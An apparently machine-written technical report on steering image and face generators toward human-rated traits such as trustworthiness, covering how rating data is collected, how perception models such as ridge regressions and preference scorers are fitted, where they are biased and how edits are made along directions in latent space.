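# Steering generative models toward human-rated traits with learned perception models

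## Generators, human ratings and the model that stands in for the raters

Steering a generator toward a human-rated trait means adjusting a model that makes images, faces or voices so that people would rate its output higher, lower or at a chosen level on a quality such as trustworthiness, attractiveness or memorability. People first rate a set of examples, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. A steering method then uses these predictions, instead of new human ratings, to guide changes to the generator's output. Psychologists use the technique to make faces for experiments on first impressions, and machine-learning researchers use closely related methods to make generated pictures more visually appealing.

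Suppose a researcher wants to change a computer-generated face so that most viewers find it more trustworthy. The obvious method is to alter the face, show it to people and keep whatever raises their ratings, but this gets expensive quickly. For *Deep models of superficial face judgments*, Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues (2022) collected ratings of about 1,000 synthetic faces on 34 attributes. At least 30 people judged each face on each attribute, and a participant earned $1.50 for a session covering 100 different faces. At that rate, rating one face on one trait costs about 45 cents. A long search for one finished face can go through 10,000 candidates, which would cost $4,500 and take 3,000 sessions.

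A perception model is trained on human ratings to predict how people would rate a new output, which removes most of the need to collect new ratings. Once Peterson and colleagues had fitted theirs to just over a million judgments, they could predict ratings for any face from their generator without recruiting more raters.

### What a generator does

Zhu and Isola's (2025) encyclopedia entry *Generative Modeling* describes generative models as statistical models that learn to produce samples following the distribution of their training data. A model trained on photographs of cats, for example, produces new photographs of cats. Conditional versions also take instructions, such as a text prompt. For steering, it is useful to picture a generator as a function that takes a vector of numbers, often with a prompt, and outputs an image or a voice.

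The face generator in the trustworthiness study was StyleGAN2, trained on 70,000 photographs. It converts a list of 512 random numbers into a second list of 512, which its later layers turn into a face of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Either list determines the face, so either can serve as the latent vector, the list of numbers from which a generator produces one output. Peterson and colleagues used the second list because it gave better results in all their analyses.

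Many current image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. In training, as *Revisiting Diffusion Models* (2025) describes it, the network receives clean images mixed with noise in varying proportions and has to predict the clean image. Generation then runs as follows:

1. Draw an array of random numbers, the starting noise.
2. From this array, the noise level and any prompt, the network estimates what the finished output will be. This is the clean estimate.
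3. Blend the current array with the clean estimate, giving the estimate little weight early and nearly all of it at the end. Many versions add a little fresh noise here.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no noise remains.

The clean estimate has a simple formula. If x₀ is a clean image, ε is random noise and aₜ is a number that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise grows, then the noisy image is

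xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

Solving for x₀ gives (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ε) / √aₜ. The true ε is unknown during generation, so the network's noise prediction is used instead, as *Uncovering Semantic Selectivity of Latent Groups in Higher Visual Cortex* (2025) describes. Many different pictures could lie under the same noise, and training to minimise squared error makes the estimate an average of them, so early clean estimates are blurry. A steering method that applies the perception model halfway through denoising therefore scores a blurry estimate, although the model was trained on finished pictures.

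As *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) explains, diffusion often runs in the smaller space of an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and restores them. A decoder then produces the pixels. Flow models learn a path from noise to data instead of a sequence of denoising steps, but for steering purposes they behave much like diffusion models.

### What steering may change

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) treats a generator as a system under control, in the engineering sense, and defines a control input as any degree of freedom that a user or designer tunes. The control variable, which a steering method is allowed to change, is usually one of four things.

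| Control variable | What it is | What a change affects |
|---|---|---|
| Latent vector | The numbers behind one output, such as StyleGAN2's 512 | That output |
| Starting noise | The random array from which a diffusion model begins | One output, under an unchanged prompt |
| Prompt embedding | The numbers into which a text encoder converts the prompt | Every output made from that embedding |
| Model weights | The generator's own parameters | Every later output |

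Some methods also adjust the partly denoised array between steps, which amounts to changing a diffusion model's latent vector partway through generation. The choice between changing the weights and leaving them alone depends partly on computation. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, note that methods that leave the weights alone don't require training the generator but can take more computation per output. Changing the weights requires training but can reduce the computation needed for each output.

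### The problem in symbols

Write u for the control variable, G(u) for the output that the generator produces from it, and R for the perception model. To make a face look as trustworthy as possible, steering chooses u to

maximise R(G(u))

To bring the face to a requested value c on the rating scale, it chooses u to

minimise |R(G(u)) − c|

Neither line contains a person. The real aim is H, the mean rating that the intended viewers would give if they saw the output and answered the rating question. Nobody observes H exactly; a panel of 30 raters estimates it. For any output x,

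|H(x) − c| ≤ |R(x) − c| + |H(x) − R(x)|

Steering shrinks the first term on the right. The second term is the perception model's error, which a steering method cannot measure and may increase, because maximising R favours outputs that R scores too high. This report calls the problem exploitation; many papers call it reward hacking. Suppose a face starts at 45 on a 100-point scale and the target is 60. Steering stops when R gives 60. If a new panel's mean rating is 52, the face is 8 points short of the target even though the method met its own criterion.

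A third quantity is the score from an auditor, a second perception model that plays no part in choosing u. If R rises while the auditor's score stays flat, something has probably gone wrong. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence that steering worked, because models trained on similar faces and similar raters can make the same mistakes. Only new ratings from people measure H.

R and H are easy to confuse in recent systems. *ScoreDial* (2026) fits a regressor to human ratings, conditions the generator so that its output lands near c, and then closes the remaining gap during sampling. Both stages operate on the regressor's scale. This design is sensible, but it means the method closes the gap in predicted rating.

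Maximising R with no other constraint could also carry the output far from anything the generator would normally make. Uehara and colleagues therefore state the goal for a whole distribution of outputs. Let q be the distribution that the unsteered generator produces and p the steered one. The aim is to maximise

E[r(x)] − α · KL(p ‖ q)

where E is the average over outputs from p, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far p has moved from q, and r is the score to be raised. Much of the literature calls r a reward, and *Steepest Guidance* (2026) notes that researchers often treat the whole task as an optimal control problem with the reward as its objective. The best p is proportional to q(x) · exp(r(x)/α). With α equal to one rating point, an output that scores one point above another gains a factor of about 2.7 in relative probability; a smaller α chases the score harder, and a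 larger one stays closer to the original generator. For "as trustworthy as possible", r is simply R. For a requested value one can set r(x) = −(R(x) − c)², which is, up to a constant factor, what follows from treating c as a measurement of the image with Gaussian error. The KL term protects against strange pictures. It does nothing directly about ordinary-looking faces that R happens to misjudge.

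### What a rating records

This procedure does not measure whether anyone is trustworthy. A synthetic face belongs to no real person, so there is no actual trait for its rating to match. Even for photographs of real people, Sutherland and Young (2022) write that trait impressions from faces have at best limited accuracy, although a single glimpse is enough to form one. Peterson and colleagues describe their measurements as systematic biases and stereotypes that the raters share. They attach the same warning to the public dataset, adding that users who miss the distinction between these impressions and people's actual traits risk perpetuating those biases.

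H is therefore always the average of a particular group's ratings. Of the 4,157 people who supplied the ratings for the face models, 2,935 identified as White, and the sample came mainly from the United States. A face steered to look trustworthy according to these ratings may not look trustworthy to other viewers.

The average also depends on what the raters have just seen. In an experiment in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), everyone rated the same four job candidates and then saw further profiles with unmodified real faces, retouched versions of those faces, or AI-generated faces chosen for high attractiveness (mean 5.75 on a 7-point scale, compared with 2.99 for real faces). People who had seen the AI-generated faces gave lower ratings to identical real candidates for hireability, advancement and trustworthiness. The evidence is moderate (adjusted one-sided P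 values of 0.037, 0.037 and 0.011), but it suggests that comparing ratings across sessions can be misleading, because H can change for the same picture.

### What a prompt can reach

Typing "a trustworthy face" into an image generator may be enough for a rough change, but prompts give imprecise control, and two studies have measured how imprecise it is.

Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate what a model can produce from what a user can make it produce. They split a user's shortfall into a producibility gap, between the best conceivable output and the best the model can make, and a steerability gap, between the best the model can make and what the user gets. To isolate the steerability gap, they asked people to use up to five prompts to recreate a goal image that the model had generated and so could certainly produce. The main study covered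 10 text-to-image models, 554 goal images and 277 participants, and separate annotators judged the results.

The annotators rated 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. The fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first in only 62% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Some of that improvement owed little to skill. The researchers had a language model rewrite each user's first prompt without seeing the goal or any generated image, then took the best resulting image. With as many tries as the users had, this blind rewriting achieved 52% of the users' improvement, and with 20 rewrites it achieved 87%.

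A second experiment, with 500 participants and one older model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, let people pick between small changes to the image's underlying numbers instead of rewording the prompt. The last image beat the first about 55% of the time when people used text, and 74% when they chose between pictures and a learned policy set the size of the changes. DreamSim, a model of human visual similarity, was used both to score these comparisons and to supply the reward for training the policy, so in the terms above, the experiment had an R and no auditor. This is less of a concern because DreamSim's ranking of models had roughly matched human ratings in the main study, and picture choices without the learned policy still reached 62%.

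Recreating a whole image is harder than shifting one trait, since thousands of different faces would count as more trustworthy. Cheng and colleagues ran a closer comparison, asking image models for specific quantities and measuring the results. They define the reachable set as all the measured values that some permitted input can produce, within a chosen tolerance. When asked for between 0 and 20 objects on a white background, across 80 kinds of object, the best model produced counts that correlated above 0.9 with the requested numbers but were still off by about 3.5 objects. Prompts gave worse control over an object's location and none over colour saturation, a single number between 0 and 1. These findings hold only for the models and prompt templates tested, and newer generators may well count better. The results still show that a prompt can push a quantity in the right direction and miss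 the requested value. A request for "somewhat more trustworthy" also doesn't specify how far the face should move on the raters' scale.

Steering with a perception model lets an algorithm choose u, guided by the predicted rating R(G(u)). Gradient steering repeatedly computes the derivative of this rating with respect to u, which gives the direction that raises the rating fastest, and moves u a small step that way. Jeon and Kim (2026) point out in *RadAG* that the usual form for diffusion models has to carry the calculation back through the entire generator at every step. Search needs no derivative. It generates many candidates, scores each with the perception model and keeps or varies the best. In an everyday version from Chicago Booth's *Looking for a Trustworthy Face?*, a wedding photographer takes 100 pictures of a couple and uses the model to pick out the ones that make the right impression.

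## Collecting ratings and fitting the perception model

Building a perception model requires deciding what to ask people, whom to ask, which items to show and how often, and which numbers computed from each item to use to predict the answers. Peterson and colleagues describe these decisions for their face study in enough detail to take them one at a time. They released their data as the One Million Impressions dataset.

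### The question and the scale

Participants moved a continuous slider between two descriptions, such as "trustworthy" and "not trustworthy". The researchers didn't define the traits, so each person relied on their own understanding of the words. That suits a study of first impressions, but it means the model learns the raters' interpretation of a trait, which may differ from what a designer wants. In these data, faces rated as more memorable were also rated as more attractive, whereas earlier research found that the faces people actually remember tend to be less attractive. A designer who wants faces that people will remember would do better to take training labels from a memory test, because the slider only records opinions about memorability.

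Opposite words don't always get mirror-image ratings. *Learning to see people like people* (Song, Atalla and colleagues, 2017) used a dataset in which 15 people rated each of 2,222 face photographs from 1 to 9 on 40 traits, arranged as 20 pairs of opposites. It applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of traits that account for most of the variation. If the opposites were exact mirror images, 20 components would account for all the variation, but it took 24 to reach 95%. A slider with one word at each end avoids this problem by forcing both words onto a single dimension, though some raters may not think of them that way.

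The other items in the set also affect the ratings. In the One Million Impressions data, trustworthiness and dominance correlated at −0.81, while earlier studies typically found about −0.2. Smartness and attractiveness were uncorrelated (0.01), although earlier studies reported correlations as high as about 0.8 between competence and attractiveness. The synthetic faces included children, and when Peterson and colleagues re-ran the correlations within narrower age ranges, they found that this explained part of the discrepancy for attractiveness but not the one for trustworthiness and dominance. A perception model learns these associations from the ratings, so one fitted to this dataset will tend to predict lower dominance for faces it rates as more trustworthy.

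### Items, raters and repeats

Peterson and colleagues generated about 10,000 faces with a StyleGAN2 setting that gives up some variety for better quality. They inspected the faces by hand, rejected any with distortions, stray hands, blotches of colour or implausible headgear, and kept the first 1,004 that passed. This makes the ratings cleaner, but it means the model gets no ratings of slightly flawed faces, which a steering method can easily produce.

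Each participant first looked at 25 example faces to get a sense of the range, then rated faces on only one trait. A session had 120 trials, made up of 100 different faces and 20 repeats. The study took 10,974 sessions, or about 323 per trait. At $1.50 a session, that comes to roughly $480 per trait before platform fees.

The 20 repeats show whether a rater gives the same face a similar rating twice. In the later experiments that tested steered faces, the researchers excluded anyone whose second ratings correlated negatively with their first. More importantly for interpretation, repeats help distinguish a rater who truly finds a face untrustworthy from one who moved the slider carelessly.

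Training labels are less noisy when each item has more ratings. Suppose individual ratings of one face vary with a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale. The mean of 5 ratings then has a standard error of about 9 points, and the mean of 30 has one of about 3.7. With 5 raters per face, a 10-point difference between two faces could easily be due to which raters saw them.

### Ratings or choices between two items

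A slider collects absolute ratings. People use sliders differently, though, and two raters with the same impression may answer 55 and 70. The alternative is to show two items and ask which has more of the trait, which removes this difference. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each item i a score sᵢ and sets the probability that a person chooses i over j to

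P(i over j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

An image has a 50% chance of being chosen over one with an equal score, a 73% chance if its score is 1 higher and an 88% chance if its score is 2 higher. Fitting the model means minimising the sum of −log P(winner over loser), which finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable. If a neural network computes the score s from the image, the same sum is its training loss.

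The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. This is a problem for someone who requests a specific value, though not for someone who wants "as attractive as possible". A request for 60 on the raters' scale has no meaning until someone either anchors the scores to absolute ratings or defines a rescaled version of them as the scale. *ScoreDial* takes the second approach for one of its four label sets, the visual complexity of interiors, whose 0–100 scores came from a Bradley–Terry fit to pairwise choices.

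The number of possible pairs also grows quickly with the number of images. 1,004 faces make 503,506 pairs, so studies collect ratings for only a fraction of them. Many save effort by asking for rankings, since ranking four images yields six pairs, but those six reflect one person's opinion and carry less information than six separate judgements. Studies must also decide how to handle ties. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) found in a pilot comparison that showing two images with a tie option led to better rater agreement and user engagement than showing two or four images without one. Its loss function treats a tie as half a win for each image.

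### Features and ridge regression

With the labels in hand, the next choice is the features, the numbers that describe each item to the model. Peterson and colleagues used the 512 numbers of StyleGAN2's latent vector and fitted a linear model for each trait:

predicted rating = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w₅₁₂z₅₁₂

With 1,004 faces there are fewer than two faces per weight, and ordinary least squares would spend many of the weights on fitting noise. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights. It chooses w to minimise

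Σᵢ (yᵢ − w₀ − w·zᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

where yᵢ is the mean rating of face i. At λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares, and as λ grows the weights shrink towards zero and the predictions towards the overall mean. The researchers chose λ by 10-fold cross-validation: divide the faces into ten parts, fit on nine, test on the tenth, and rotate until each part has served as the test. The accuracy figures are averages over the held-out parts.

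If a researcher uses the same held-out data to choose a setting and to measure accuracy, the reported accuracy will be a little too high. The effect is small when the researcher chooses only λ, but it grows when they also choose among several sets of features. For this reason, *ScoreDial*, whose ridge models learned from only 100 to 479 rated images, reports accuracy from a second, outer round of cross-validation.

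Besides latent vectors, the other common kind of feature comes from a network trained to recognise images, with its weights frozen. Song and colleagues compared six such networks, fitting ridge regression to compressed versions of their features. The best was VGG16, trained to classify objects, and the three networks trained only on faces did worse on most traits. Training VGG16 further on the ratings didn't improve its predictions. Song and colleagues suggest that a face-recognition network learns what sets individuals apart, while trait impressions depend on what different people's faces have in common. They didn't test this, and Peterson and colleagues cite other work in which networks trained on identity predict trait ratings well. For traits tied to expression, such as "happy" or "cold", simple distances between facial landmarks did about as well as VGG16.

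The choice of features depends on more than prediction accuracy. Peterson and colleagues chose StyleGAN2's features partly because the generator can turn a changed latent vector back into a face. But a photograph doesn't come with a latent vector, so before the model can score it, someone has to run a slow search for a vector that approximately reproduces it. Recognition features can be computed for an image from any source, so they are the natural choice when one perception model has to work with several generators. However, they can't be turned directly back into an image, so a steering method has to provide a way to do that.

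### How accurate the model can be

For most traits, Peterson and colleagues report a cross-validated R² between just over 0.5 and almost 0.8. R² is the share of the variance in mean ratings that the model predicts. The model predicted "typical", "familiar" and "gay" less well.

R² can be converted into an error in points on the rating scale. If the mean ratings of different faces have a standard deviation of 10 points, an R² of 0.6 leaves a typical error of 10 × √0.4, or about 6.3 points, which is larger than the difference between a request for 60 and a request for 55. This figure is an average over faces like those in the training set, and the error may be larger on the faces that steering selects.

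Because the ratings are noisy, even a perfect model could not predict them exactly. To estimate the limit, the researchers randomly split each face's ratings into two halves, averaged each half, correlated the two sets of averages across faces and squared the correlation. They then took the mean over 100 such splits. The models came closest to this split-half reliability for "familiar" and "looks like you", so their poor accuracy on these traits reflects disagreement among raters more than a failure of the model. Raters disagree about which faces look familiar largely because they know different people.

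Split-half reliability is a useful ceiling but a low one. Write r for the correlation between the two halves. If each rating is a true mean for that face plus independent noise, the average of all 30 ratings is less noisy than the average of 15, and a model that knew every true mean would reach

R² = 2r / (1 + r)

If the split-half correlation is r = 0.8, its square is 0.64, but a perfect model's squared correlation with the average of all raters would be 0.89. Song and colleagues found the same effect. On all 40 traits, their model correlated better with the raters' average than the two halves of the raters correlated with each other, and they point out that these are different kinds of correlation. A model that matches split-half reliability may therefore still have considerable room to improve, and the comparison is weak evidence that a model predicts impressions as well as people do.

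To find out where better accuracy comes from, Peterson and colleagues refitted their models on reduced data:

| What they varied | Range | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100 to 1,000 | Kept rising to the end of the range for every trait except feminine/masculine, which levelled off early |
| Ratings per face | 5 to 30 | Rose considerably, except for feminine/masculine and age, on which people disagree less |
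| Feature dimensions | 10 to 512 | Levelled off quickly; about 10 dimensions may account for most of what the model can predict |

The gains from extra ratings diminished more slowly than the gains from extra faces. Spending the whole budget on new faces with only a few ratings each is therefore probably a poor choice for a subjective trait, though a few ratings may be enough for a trait like apparent age.

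Even if 10 directions in the latent space account for most of the model's accuracy on ordinary faces, the fitted weights on the other 500 or so aren't zero. A steering method can therefore raise the predicted rating by moving along those other directions, where the ratings provide little evidence that people will see any change.

### General-purpose preference scorers

Many researchers steer with a ready-made scorer instead of collecting ratings. Four scorers are especially common for images. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes how LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, built its aesthetic predictor. The other three were trained on comparisons between generated images: *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) and PickScore (Kirstain and colleagues).

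| Scorer | What people did | Who they were | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | Rated single images from 1 to 10 | Members of a photography contest site; AI enthusiasts | People like these would like the picture, whatever its prompt |
| ImageReward | Rated images for prompt match, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked them | Annotators from a data-labelling company | Trained annotators would rank it high for this prompt |
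| HPSv2 | Ranked images generated from the same prompt | 57 contractors without art training | Paid non-experts would prefer it for this prompt |
| PickScore | Chose between two images for a prompt they had written, or declared a tie | Thousands of users of a web app | The person who wrote the prompt would pick it |

None of the four predicts trustworthiness, memorability or any other single trait. Each predicts a different kind of general preference. PickScore's labels reflect intentions that only the user knew. When Kirstain et al. asked friends and colleagues to guess the users' choices, the guessers scored 68.0%, where random guessing gets 56.8%. PickScore scored 70.5%, and the LAION predictor scored 56.8%, the same as random guessing. PickScore's lead over people is real but limited in what it shows, because the guessers didn't know what the user had in mind and hadn't seen the half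 a million earlier choices that PickScore was trained on.

The LAION predictor's training labels match its question least closely. Schuhmann gives the question as "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" The model is linear and uses features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) found in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* that about 60% of the training images came from a photography contest whose members vote on how well a picture does within a theme such as skyscapes, so the votes are comparable only within a theme. The contest images averaged 210 votes each, while images in the other two datasets averaged fewer than 1.5 ratings, so most of their labels are one person's opinion. Schuhmann preferred the linear model because its rankings looked best to him, even though some alternatives had slightly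 lower prediction errors.

Taylor and colleagues then scored about 330,000 artworks with the predictor. It gave 6.5 or more to 208 of 214 paintings by Édouard Cortès, who painted realistic Paris street scenes, but to only 1 of 762 works by Picasso. They conclude that the predictor measures something close to photorealism. *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), which introduces a rival scorer, reports that the predictor instead favours anime and casual snapshots. The evidence for a bias towards realism is stronger, at least for art, because the report relies on a small set of hand-picked images and casual snapshots are themselves photographs.

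Agreement among annotators sets another limit. Pairs of ImageReward's annotators agreed on about 65% of comparisons. In the HPSv2 test set, ten people ranked each group of images. Annotators agreed 93% of the time when comparing images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, a much weaker model, but only 65% of the time when comparing images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and its predecessor, 1.4. Steering compares small variations on one generator's output, so a scorer can reliably tell good generators from bad ones and still be close to guessing on the comparisons that steering needs.

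General scorers can also respond to traits that nobody meant to reward. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, lightened and darkened the skin in face images by controlled amounts, changing nothing else. On 210 real photographs, the LAION predictor gave its highest scores near the unaltered image. On 54 generated images, it scored darker skin higher, and picking the best-scoring of four candidates shifted skin tone by about one step on a six-step scale. Xu treats the result on generated images as a rendering artefact that misrepresents how the scorer responds to real faces. That is a fair reading for an audit of the scorer, but steering a generator involves scoring only generated images, so the result on those images is the relevant one.

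### Vision-language models as raters

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, could replace the human raters altogether. Each rating would then cost a fraction of a cent, and fatigue would not affect the results. The evidence so far suggests that these models reproduce the broad pattern of human judgements better than they reproduce individual judgements.

Gürkan, Njoki and Suchow (2025), in *Replicating Human Social Perception in Generative AI*, tested whether three models from 2024 rate faces as the valence-dominance theory predicts. The theory holds that impressions of faces vary mainly along two dimensions, one close to trustworthiness and the other to dominance. Each model rated 120 faces on 13 traits from 1 to 7, following the instructions that human participants had received in a study across 11 world regions. The researchers then ran a principal component analysis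 of each model's ratings. All three models met the criteria for replication, which required the first component to correlate above 0.7 with trustworthiness and below 0.5 with dominance, and the second to show the reverse.

A closer comparison shows weaker agreement. On a similarity index with a maximum of 1, the first component matched every region almost perfectly (0.97 to 0.98), but the second scored only 0.65 to 0.79, too low to count as similar for any region. The published similarity values for Gemini and Claude are also identical in every cell, although the two models' components differ, which suggests a mistake in at least one of the tables. More importantly, the test measures only how traits go together, so a model could link trustworthiness with warmth exactly as people do and still judge different faces to be trustworthy. Fitting a perception model depends on ratings of individual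 faces, and this study doesn't report how well the models' ratings of those faces agreed with people's.

Miyazaki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation*, did compare individual choices. They bred simulated soft-bodied creatures over many generations by showing a small vision-language model two creatures at a time and asking which moved more "adorably", "weirdly" or "solemnly". Because such models can favour whichever image comes first, they asked each question twice with the positions swapped and accepted only consistent answers. Nine students then did the same task from the same starting populations, each making 30 choices per generation for 20 generations.

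In the first generation, the model and the students judged the same pairs. They agreed on 43% of choices for "adorably", 56% for "solemnly" and 62% for "weirdly", compared with 50% expected by chance. Each figure is based on 90 choices, so it could vary by about ten points either way by chance, and only "weirdly" differs from 50% by more than that. The creatures that evolved still had much in common. Both the students and the model favoured wide, spreading movements for "weirdly" and nearly square bodies for "solemnly", although the students preferred solid squares and the model often chose hollow ones.

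The two results are compatible, because selection over many generations adds up weak tendencies that are barely visible in a single choice. But the claim that the final creatures are similar rests mostly on the researchers' own impression. Their only numerical map of the similarity uses descriptions written by the same model that did the judging, and nobody asked new people to rate the model's creatures. The students also judged in Japanese, while the model judged in English.

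A larger comparison supports this. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) had several models rate the visual similarity of 64,620 pairs of rock photographs from 1 to 9. Averaged over the 30 types of rock, the ratings correlated strongly with people's. The correlation was modest for single pairs, but much of the shortfall is probably noise in the human ratings, since most pairs had only one or two. The models also used the scale differently from people. GPT-4o gave more low ratings, and a prompt that encouraged it to use the middle of the scale spread its ratings out but didn't make them match people's.

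A vision-language model is thus a plausible source of rough rankings, and newer models than these may well do better. Its absolute values are unreliable until someone has fitted its answers to human ratings. Researchers can check a model by having people rate a few hundred of the same items and computing the item-level correlation between its answers and the human ratings, which takes little work compared with full data collection.

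### Whose impressions the average contains

The raters in the One Million Impressions study were mostly White Americans, and the faces were also unbalanced. StyleGAN2 generates few Black faces, and the model fell further short of split-half reliability for the attribute "Black" than for most others. Peterson and colleagues think the shortage of faces is a likelier cause than the make-up of the raters, because Black participants were the second-largest group of raters and attributes for groups with fewer raters had smaller gaps. They draw no firm conclusion. Recruiting more varied raters would not fix a shortage of items, or vice versa.

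Even among similar raters, people disagree, and the disagreement has a structure. The rating that person j gives to face i can be written as

rating = overall mean + face effect(i) + rater effect(j) + private taste(i, j) + noise

The face effect is the part of a face's rating that raters share. The rater effect is one person's tendency to rate all faces high or low. Private taste is one person's particular liking for one face, and it can be separated from noise only if that person rates the same face more than once.

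Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov (2022), in *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces*, review estimates of how much of the variance in ratings is shared across raters and how much is individual. In an early study of attractiveness, about 33% of the variance was shared and between 26% and 45% was individual, depending on whether the rater effect counts as taste. In their own data, from 99 people who rated 120 neutral faces, the shared part was about 60% for masculinity and femininity and under 4% for trustworthiness.

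Averaging partly explains how Peterson and colleagues could predict trustworthiness well despite that last figure. If two raters' answers correlate at only 0.1, the mean of 30 raters still has a reliability of 30 × 0.1 / (1 + 29 × 0.1), or 0.77. The choice of faces probably explains some of the rest, because neutral portraits give raters less to agree on than a set that includes smiles, scowls and children. A perception model can therefore predict the average rating well without predicting much about how any one viewer will respond.

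The average can even move in the opposite direction from some viewers' ratings. Suppose 30 raters all give a face 50 for trustworthiness, and a steering method then adds a broad smile. Twenty raters find the smile friendly and answer 65, while ten find it false and answer 35. The mean rises to (20 × 65 + 10 × 35) / 30 = 55, although no individual rating rose by 5 points. If the raters had split evenly, the mean would have stayed at 50, and a model fitted to it would predict that the smile makes no difference. Split-half reliability does little to reveal this disagreement, because with enough raters both halves contain the two groups in similar proportions and their averages agree.

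The usual ways of building general scorers make such splits harder to find. The photography contest data behind the LAION predictor include the full spread of votes for each image, and unconventional pictures tend to divide voters, but the predictor was trained only on the averages. *HPSv3* (2025), a successor to HPSv2, had 9 to 19 people judge most pairs of images and kept only the pairs for which confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. This filtering makes the labels cleaner but removes the pairs on which tastes differ.

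The simplest precaution is to store each rating with an anonymous rater number and look at the spread before averaging. If groups emerge, each can have its own perception model. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits separate preference models to the 631 Pick-a-Pic users who had made the most choices, holding back 50 choices from each to test the predictions. Individual models are harder to fit for traits, since few people have rated hundreds of faces for trustworthiness. Albohn and colleagues estimate that applying Peterson and colleagues' approach to one person would take over a thousand judgements, and they propose a method that uses fewer to build each participant's own picture of a trustworthy face.

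## Moving an image along a rated direction in latent space

If a perception model is a linear function of the latent vector, steering takes a single addition. The ridge models that Peterson and colleagues fitted have this form, w₀ + w·z, where z is a face's latent vector and w holds the fitted weights. The gradient of this formula is w for every face, so the same direction always raises the predicted rating fastest. To steer a face, one adds a multiple of w to its latent vector and runs the generator on the result:

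z′ = z + βw

Adding βw to a face's latent vector z changes its predicted rating, w₀ + w·z, by β‖w‖². If ‖w‖² = 4, raising the rating by 6 points requires β = 6/4 = 1.5. The latent vector then moves β‖w‖ = 3 units, the shortest move that raises the prediction by 6. A negative β lowers the rating. If the fitted function is curved, its gradient varies from face to face, but the method is otherwise the same. Sobieszek's *Generative Neural Networks for Experimental Manipulation of Complex Psychological Impressions* fits a function to ratings of random latent points and shifts each face along the gradient.

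The arithmetic is exact for the predicted rating R but not for the human rating H. Part of w reflects noise in the training ratings, and movement along that part changes only R. If the noise part is orthogonal to the rest of w and contributes 1 of the 4 units in ‖w‖², the 6-point edit raises H by only 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 points. Shrinkage in ridge regression has the opposite effect because it tends to understate how steeply ratings rise. We can't tell from the formula which error is larger, so people have to rate the edited faces.

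### Twenty validation experiments

Peterson and colleagues preregistered 20 such experiments, one for each combination of ten attributes and two types of face. They chose some attributes with accurate models and some with inaccurate ones: age, feminine/masculine, skinny/fat, trustworthy, attractive, dominant, smart, outgoing, memorable and familiar. The faces were either new StyleGAN2 images or photographs from the Chicago Face Database, split almost evenly among East Asian, Black, Latin American and White people. For each photograph, they used gradient descent to adjust a latent vector until a face-recognition network produced similar features for the photograph and the generated copy.

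Each experiment used 50 faces at three levels of one attribute: its mean rating in the original data, and half a standard deviation below and above that mean. These levels were target ratings, so β differed from face to face. Each participant rated all 150 images on that attribute, plus 30 repeats. The analysis included 1,000 of the 1,022 people recruited, with 50 in each experiment.

In 19 of the 20 experiments, ratings rose with the requested level (every t(98) above 2.69, every P at most 0.008). The exception was "familiar" on real photographs, where the trend was slightly downward and not significant (t(98) = −1.60, P = 0.112). This didn't surprise the researchers, who had included "familiar" because its model predicted ratings poorly. Poor held-out accuracy is a useful sign here that steering may fail, but an imperfect one, because the same model worked on synthetic faces.

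The tested range was modest. If mean ratings follow a normal distribution, about 62% of unedited faces are already more than half a standard deviation from the mean. The experiments therefore show that the method works within the ordinary variation among faces, but they didn't test stronger edits. A positive trend also doesn't show that ratings changed by the predicted amount. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the model predicts a 10-point difference between the lowest and highest versions, but a consistent difference of 3 points could also produce a positive trend. Participants saw all three versions of every face, which may have made small differences easier to notice than if they had seen only one. Sobieszek's smaller validation avoided this by assigning different participants to each of five levels.

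The vector w also suits only the average rater. *Individualized models of social judgments and context-dependent representations* (2025) confirms that most of the meaningful variance in judgements such as trustworthiness is specific to individual raters, so the best direction may be quite different for some viewers.

### Traits that move together

Let s and t be the weight vectors for two traits. Adding βs to an image's latent vector changes the predicted rating of the second trait by β(s·t), which is zero only if the two weight vectors are perpendicular. When Peterson and colleagues made faces look smarter, some of the faces acquired glasses or a different expression. Making faces look more outgoing added smiles, as expected, but also made glasses rounder and more cartoonish. Trustworthiness and dominance are especially hard to separate because their ratings correlated at −0.81.

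The standard remedy is to subtract from s the part that points along t:

s′ = s − t(s·t)/‖t‖²

In a two-dimensional latent space with s = (2, 0) and t = (1, 1), ‖s‖² = 4 as before, so a 6-point rise in the prediction for s needs β = 1.5. This moves the latent vector by (3, 0), which also raises the prediction for t by 3 points. Since s·t = 2 and ‖t‖² = 2, removing the component of s along t gives s′ = (2, 0) − (1, 1) = (1, −1). Each unit of β along s′ raises the prediction for s by s·s′ = 2, so a 6-point rise needs β = 3 and a move of (3, −3). The prediction for t changes by 3 − 3 = 0.

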